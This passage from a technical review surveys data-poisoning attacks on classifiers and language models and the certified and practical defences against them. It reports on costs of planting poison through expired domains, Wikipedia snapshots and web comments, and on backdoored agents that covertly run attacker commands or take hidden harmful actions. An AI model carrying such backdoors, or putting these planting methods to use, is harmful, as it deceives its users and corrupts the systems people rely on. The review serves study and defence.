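Step 5 can measure average error, the error on one target, or the success of a backdoor. If the attacker can make only limited changes to existing examples, the company doesn't have to alter its training procedure. If the attacker can insert any example it likes, the company must clip each gradient to a maximum size, because one example could otherwise change the model's parameters by any amount.

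The intervals are always valid but can be far too wide. In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, whose best value is 0. Each batch has 99 honest examples with gradient θ and one hostile example with a gradient clipped at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The honest examples pull the parameter back toward 0, so no attack can move it beyond about 0.01. But step 4 moves the upper end of the interval using the gradient at the lower end, even though the parameter can't have both values at once. As a result, the honest gradients widen the interval by about 10% per step instead of narrowing it. After 40 steps the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.43, which is 43 times too wide.

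The bounds loosen further when a model has many parameters, because the method picks the worst examples separately for each one. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the same examples are unlikely to be the worst for every parameter. They demonstrate the method on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving data. *Abstract Gradient Training* extends the method to privacy and to deleting people's data from trained models, and uses mixed-integer programming to tighten the bounds.

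*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the looseness by describing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker changes, and equations link each step's parameters to the next. Each solution that a commercial solver finds is a real attack. The solver also proves bounds on the damage any attack can do, and these serve as certificates. When the worst attack found matches the bound, the defender knows the exact worst case.

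The method is limited to small problems. All the experiments used linear models, with between 80 and 320 training examples and a limit of one hour on eight processor threads. On 100 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels, or 5%. With six or more, it still gave valid upper and lower bounds, but they did not meet within the hour. There are 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. In another test, the attacker could shift 50 of 320 labels in a medical regression, and the optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

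Earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, partly because each example matters more in a small data set. The exact method can therefore show how much of a weak certificate is due to the method of proof and how much is due to the model. Both methods check an existing training procedure. They also assume a fixed starting point and data order, so the guarantee covers one particular run.

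### An attacker who watches the model learn

Partition voting and exact certification assume that the data set is complete before training starts. But a spam filter that updates after every message lets an attacker see the effect of each attempt. Bose and colleagues studied this setting, which amounts to malicious noise applied to a learner that never stops training.

Planning such an attack is a sequential decision problem, in which each hostile example causes harm now and also changes what later examples can do. Searching all possible strategies is hopeless, so Bose and colleagues use a dual bound, which avoids the search. Choose any function V(θ) of the model's parameters. Then the long-run average loss is at most

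the maximum, over every model θ and hostile example z, of [loss(θ) + average V(next model) − V(θ)].

This follows from summing the bracket over many steps of any attack. Each V(next model) cancels against the V(θ) of the following step, leaving only the first and last values of V, whose contribution to the average goes to zero as the number of steps grows. In the limit, the average loss therefore equals the average of the bracket, which can't exceed the bracket's maximum. A good V measures how much future damage the current model is already exposed to.

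Suppose a company tracks a quantity whose true mean is 0 and whose variance is 1, using the rule

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × new value.

With η = 0.05, hostile values must lie between −3 and 3. The loss is the squared error. Among functions of the form V(θ) = Cθ², the best has C ≈ 6.6.

| Situation | Long-run squared error |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.053 |
| Attacker always sends 3 | 0.095 |
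| Attacker always pushes the estimate away from 0 | about 0.11 |
| Certificate for every possible strategy | 0.124 |

The reactive attacker does more harm than the fixed one, and the certificate is only slightly above the harm it does.

Bose and colleagues use this certificate to choose an algorithm's settings, by minimizing the benign loss (the loss without an attacker) plus κ times the certificate. Cutting the learning rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the benign loss from 0.053 to 0.005 and the certificate from 0.124 to 0.035, so the lower rate is better by this criterion for any κ. However, the estimate then takes about ten times as long to follow a real change. The criterion doesn't include this delay because it is based on the assumption that clean data never changes, which is unrealistic for spam.

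For classifiers, Bose and colleagues compared five learning rates and five strengths of regularization, and chose κ by the loss on separate validation data. Each task was to tell apart two digits, two items of clothing or two CIFAR-10 classes, and they reduced each image to 30 numbers with a network that others had trained. Two kinds of gradient-based attack and simple label flipping stayed below the certificate, but a stronger attack could come closer to it. The test on chatbot ratings also used 30 numbers per answer and a linear model.

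In a separate experiment, Bose and colleagues tested a defence for estimating means in 20 dimensions. The defence added random noise to each update, and they shaped the noise by minimizing the criterion on ten sample distributions. On 50 new distributions, they report much lower errors than without a defence. Their published formulas do not explain this gain, because both the benign loss and the certificate rise with the amount of noise, so minimizing the criterion should lead to no noise at all.

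### What the certificates cost and what they are worth

Partition voting is the most practical of these methods for neural networks, but it lowers accuracy, and every prediction requires running all the models. The 50-model ensemble classified 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with more than 92% for the ordinary networks in Tran and colleagues' backdoor experiments. To certify anything against the 101 messages that ruined SpamBayes, a company would need at least 202 filters, each trained on about 50 of its 10,000 messages.

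Dividing the training data among models reduces accuracy most when the data is already sparse. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify items by their links to one another. Simply dividing the links among more than about 30 models made the ensemble less accurate than a model that ignored links. The paper's method generally restores clean accuracy to between 70% and 80%. But if the attacker can change both labels and links, the data can be divided into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one change.

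Even a large certificate would not make a system secure. It proves that the hostile examples did not change a prediction, but the prediction may have been wrong anyway. It does not cover evasion of the finished filter or tampering with the software. Shared components are a particular risk, because if all 50 models use features from the same pretrained network, one hostile example in that network's training data can affect all 50 votes. The company also cannot count the hostile messages in its mail, so it never knows whether the attack is within the certified limit.

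Defenders of certification can reply that defences without certificates have a poor record. Sosnin and colleagues describe defences against known attacks as an arms race, and the five outlier filters that failed at 3% contamination are an example. Small certificates can also matter, because some targeted attacks are small. A certificate covering nine insertions would rule out an attack that used five poisoned files to target one program, the smaller number in Yang and colleagues' malware experiments, but not one that used 100. The company can use the certificate without knowing the true number of hostile messages, by sending predictions with narrow votes to a person for checking.

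Another reply is that ensembles usually withstand much more than their certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calls its own certificates "inherently conservative" and tests this on a language model with about a billion parameters. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, the comparisons that teach a model which answers people prefer, to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With Donald Trump as the subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against an ensemble of 20 models voting on each word or word fragment. With Starbucks, the rate fell from 24.3% to 1.6%.

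A plain vote among 20 models can certify at most ten insertions, so it cannot certify robustness to an attack on 10% of a large data set. The improvement was shown in experiments using an attack from an existing benchmark, but an attacker who knew about the vote would try to poison all 20 parts of the data.

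## Poisoned language models: is a share of the data the right limit? 2023 to 2026

An attacker could plausibly supply 10% of a small collection of preference data, but not 10% of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the open web. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a contamination rate of 0.1% means 260 million poisoned tokens. Experiments since 2025 suggest that language models don't become harder to poison as their training sets grow, as they should if the attacker's share of the data is what matters.

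### What an outsider can plant, and at what price

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated how much of a web-scale data set an outsider could control. Publishers usually release large collections of captioned images as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which is at least 40,000 images.

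The attack works even though the attacker can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit can remain in a snapshot permanently even if editors revert it within the hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though bans and limits on editing would probably stop a real attacker well short of that.

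Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, where outsiders can often post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would end up in a training set. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Of the comments they inserted into stored copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the developer's filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training set.

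At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. Both figures assume that every comment section accepts the post, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and their estimate leaves out spam protection. The estimate also covers only one set of filters.

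There is less evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. A clearer attempt to influence AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year and has few human readers. In March 2025, the news-rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some cited its articles, which suggests that they found the claims by searching the web. The report therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned their training data.

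### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest were smaller models trained at half or twice that ratio. At the standard ratio, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

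The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1% of the larger data set.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same training batch. They suspect that it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples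 each step includes.

Both backdoors are very simple. The researchers chose them partly because their effects can be measured during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. The figure of 250 may not hold for more complicated behaviour or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### Counting examples in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune language models on much smaller and more carefully chosen data sets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed as the data set grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time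 at every data set size in that range.

The formulas fitted to these results imply that the number of poisoned examples grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would add about three to five poisoned ones. Other formulas would fit the same results, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the growth is clearly very slow.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in an agent, a model that completes tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent took a harmful action alongside the requested one without telling the user. In this scenario the attacker trains and publishes the whole model, so no cap on η applies.

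In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success, defined as firing on at least 90% of triggered requests, became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical training losses, but the backdoor fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

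These runs are weaker evidence than the Llama experiments that clean data offers no protection, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They do show that a large share of poisoned data is not enough to install a backdoor. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the successfully backdoored models, 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with seven of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean.

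### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

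Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions and answers also produced none. With 30,000 lists in total, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all or none were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could link the German habit to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and the habit then does not show up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The fraction of the habit that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

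L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples and the same matching clean examples, L is 25%, so the number of poisoned examples still limits the attack.

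The effect also appeared in an image classifier and in a model that learned to cheat on tests. But in the main experiment, nearly 5% of the mixture was poisoned, far more than an outsider could plant in a web crawl, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The backdoor weakened again when the poison was so diluted that the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. The finding matters most for a company that tests new data by training on it alone. The data could pass that test, then create a backdoor when the company adds it to the rest of its training data.

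### Why the theorems still hold

The error limits for robust classifiers shrink to zero as the contamination rate η does. Under nasty noise, the limit is 2η, so a contamination rate of 0.00016% gives a limit of 0.00032% error on clean data. Yet an attacker who controls so small a share of the data can still control what a model does.

But those theorems bound only the average error on clean data, which a backdoor barely affects. Two models that behave identically on inputs without the trigger can differ in clean error by at most p, the fraction of clean data that contains the trigger. For a trigger that honest people never write, p is practically zero.

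This also suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. An attacker who wants one shop's newsletters blocked has to outweigh all the honest copies of them, but an invented phrase has no honest copies. The attacker supplied every training document that contains the phrase, and adding a billion clean pages would not change that. The attacker therefore needs only enough documents for the model to learn a new association.

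This argument is informal, since clean training can also weaken an association it never directly contradicts. Souly and colleagues saw the language-switching backdoor fade slowly when they continued training on clean text. Still, the argument fits the range of thresholds, from under 100 examples for switching languages to about 1,000 for a hidden action, better than any fixed share does.

All these attacks add or alter text. Fendley and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion, even though nasty noise is worse than malicious noise in theory because the adversary can remove chosen examples.

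### Trigger strength and learned features

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) used a model simple enough to solve exactly to analyse how the attacker's task changes when the poisoned share of the data is smaller. The clean data forms two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them all by a distance A in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and A is its strength, measured relative to the natural spread of the data in that direction.

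The classifier is a single artificial neuron trained by least squares, and the sign of its output determines the class:

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + k.

If b is fixed at zero, the neuron is a linear classifier, which learns no features. Otherwise it can also respond to the square of one feature, u·x. To represent feature learning, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

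In the linear classifier, the poisoned examples tilt w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ηA. A triggered input lies a distance A in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to ηA². With the squared feature, training makes b proportional to ηA². The feature itself is about A² on a triggered input, so the score changes by an amount proportional to ηA⁴. In both cases, the attack reaches a given success rate when the change in score reaches a fixed size. The required strength is therefore proportional to

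- η^(−1/2) without feature learning;
- η^(−1/4) with feature learning.

If the attacker's share of the data is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be 10 times stronger without feature learning but only about 3.2 times stronger with it. The figures below come from Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small shares, for a task with 93% clean accuracy and an attack that works 90% of the time.

| Contamination rate η | Trigger strength without feature learning | Trigger strength with feature learning |
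|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 16 |
| 0.0001% | 1,770 | 50 |

Clean accuracy changes only by order η², so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. Simulations based on three image collections matched both exponents closely. The attack also worked with a weaker trigger on a neural network that could learn features than on one whose features stayed almost fixed during training.

Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the constant count, but it explains that count only partly. If the attacker still uses 250 documents when the training set is 100 times larger, the theory predicts that the trigger must be 3.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a feature already aligned with the trigger, although features the neuron learned itself came fairly close. For now, the analysis is most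 useful for checking other risk estimates, because an auditor who relies on a linear model will overestimate how conspicuous a trigger has to be.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training reliably removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents through three further stages of clean training. When an agent encountered the trigger, the backdoor made it run a command chosen by the attacker.

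The attack survived and was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% in the one with 1.7 billion and 93% in the one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. A prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a 93% success rate would correspond to about an 8% chance of success per attempt.

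Hu and colleagues also reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, using the rare string. In a single training run, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents, but an attacker cannot count on 250 documents to produce a behaviour like this one.

Other experiments found that later training removed most of the effect:

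| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Switching to German after a trigger | Examples of German questions with English answers | Almost nothing |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Favouring one company over its rival, without a trigger | General chat and safety examples | A bias of 2.6 points, down from 19 |
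| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Running a command after a trigger | Instructions, preferences and practice at computer tasks | Success on 93% of prompts with a file path as the trigger |

The results probably differ partly because the later training covered different things. Souly and colleagues used examples that directly trained the model not to answer in German, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that way. Hu and colleagues' clean data contained nothing about the trigger, so it didn't train the model to respond to the trigger differently. Graf and colleagues planted a bias that affects ordinary questions, which are closer to what general training covers.

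In larger models, the bias survived fine-tuning less well, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived better. All of these models are small by current standards, so extending either trend to the largest ones would be guesswork. Developers can't assume that ordinary later training will remove the effects of poisoning.

### Defences at the scale of the web

The best-understood defence is to check where data came from and whether it has changed. If a publisher lists a cryptographic hash of every image, computed from the file's exact contents, users can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This prevents the attack on expired domains, provided that the images were clean when the publisher recorded them. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, publishers added hashes to six of the data sets the group had studied.

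But harmless changes to an image, such as resizing, also alter its hash. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep more images, but an attacker could design images to fool it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a while and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

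Official guidance mostly follows this work. In 2025, NIST recommended that publishers provide hashes and that users verify them, and warned that finding poisoned text in a large training set may be very difficult. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, discusses both the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks. It advises organizations to record where their data came from and to protect the data with hashes and digital signatures. The advice is sensible, but a hash can't show whether a web page was already poisoned when the crawler found it.

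Graf and colleagues tested filtering, which is supposed to deal with such pages. Removing duplicate documents did not change how much planted text survived. Quality filters removed many pages with planted comments, but also most pages with genuine ones. Having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

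Developers can use their survival estimate to check a finished data pipeline, and could also use it to choose filter settings. But a filter has to be extremely thorough when the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. If 2,500 of them reach the filter, catching 90% still leaves 250. Hu and colleagues add that some of their poisoned documents were ordinary prose with no unusual strings, which gives a filter very little to detect.

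A developer can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. Standard benchmarks are no help, because backdoored models score about as well as clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with three other approaches:

- watching the commands that the agent issues;
- sampling the model's output at a setting that makes it more random, so that the hidden action sometimes appears without the trigger;
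- comparing the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way.

Hu and colleagues' command monitor caught every harmful command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, the harmful commands were all the same, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different attack. Monitoring still has a practical advantage over searching for triggers, because an agent has to issue a command to do this kind of damage, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking commands before they run, limiting an agent's permissions, and asking a person to approve risky actions. Neither monitoring nor these measures would stop a model from repeating a planted false claim.

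Of these defences, only hashes come with a guarantee, and the other methods that offer one are far from working at this scale. Partition voting needs at least 500 models to certify anything against 250 inserted documents. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Differential privacy could ensure that 250 documents raise the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, but only with a privacy loss of 0.004 per document, which requires a lot of noise.

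Detection methods face similar problems. When 0.00016% of the data is poisoned, the lemma behind spectral signatures requires the poisoned and clean representations to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. Tracing an attack through influence estimates usually requires an example of the bad behaviour. But the finding that attacks need a constant number of poisoned documents applies to ordinary training, and better methods may be possible. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, the best defence could tolerate more poisoned documents as the training set grows.
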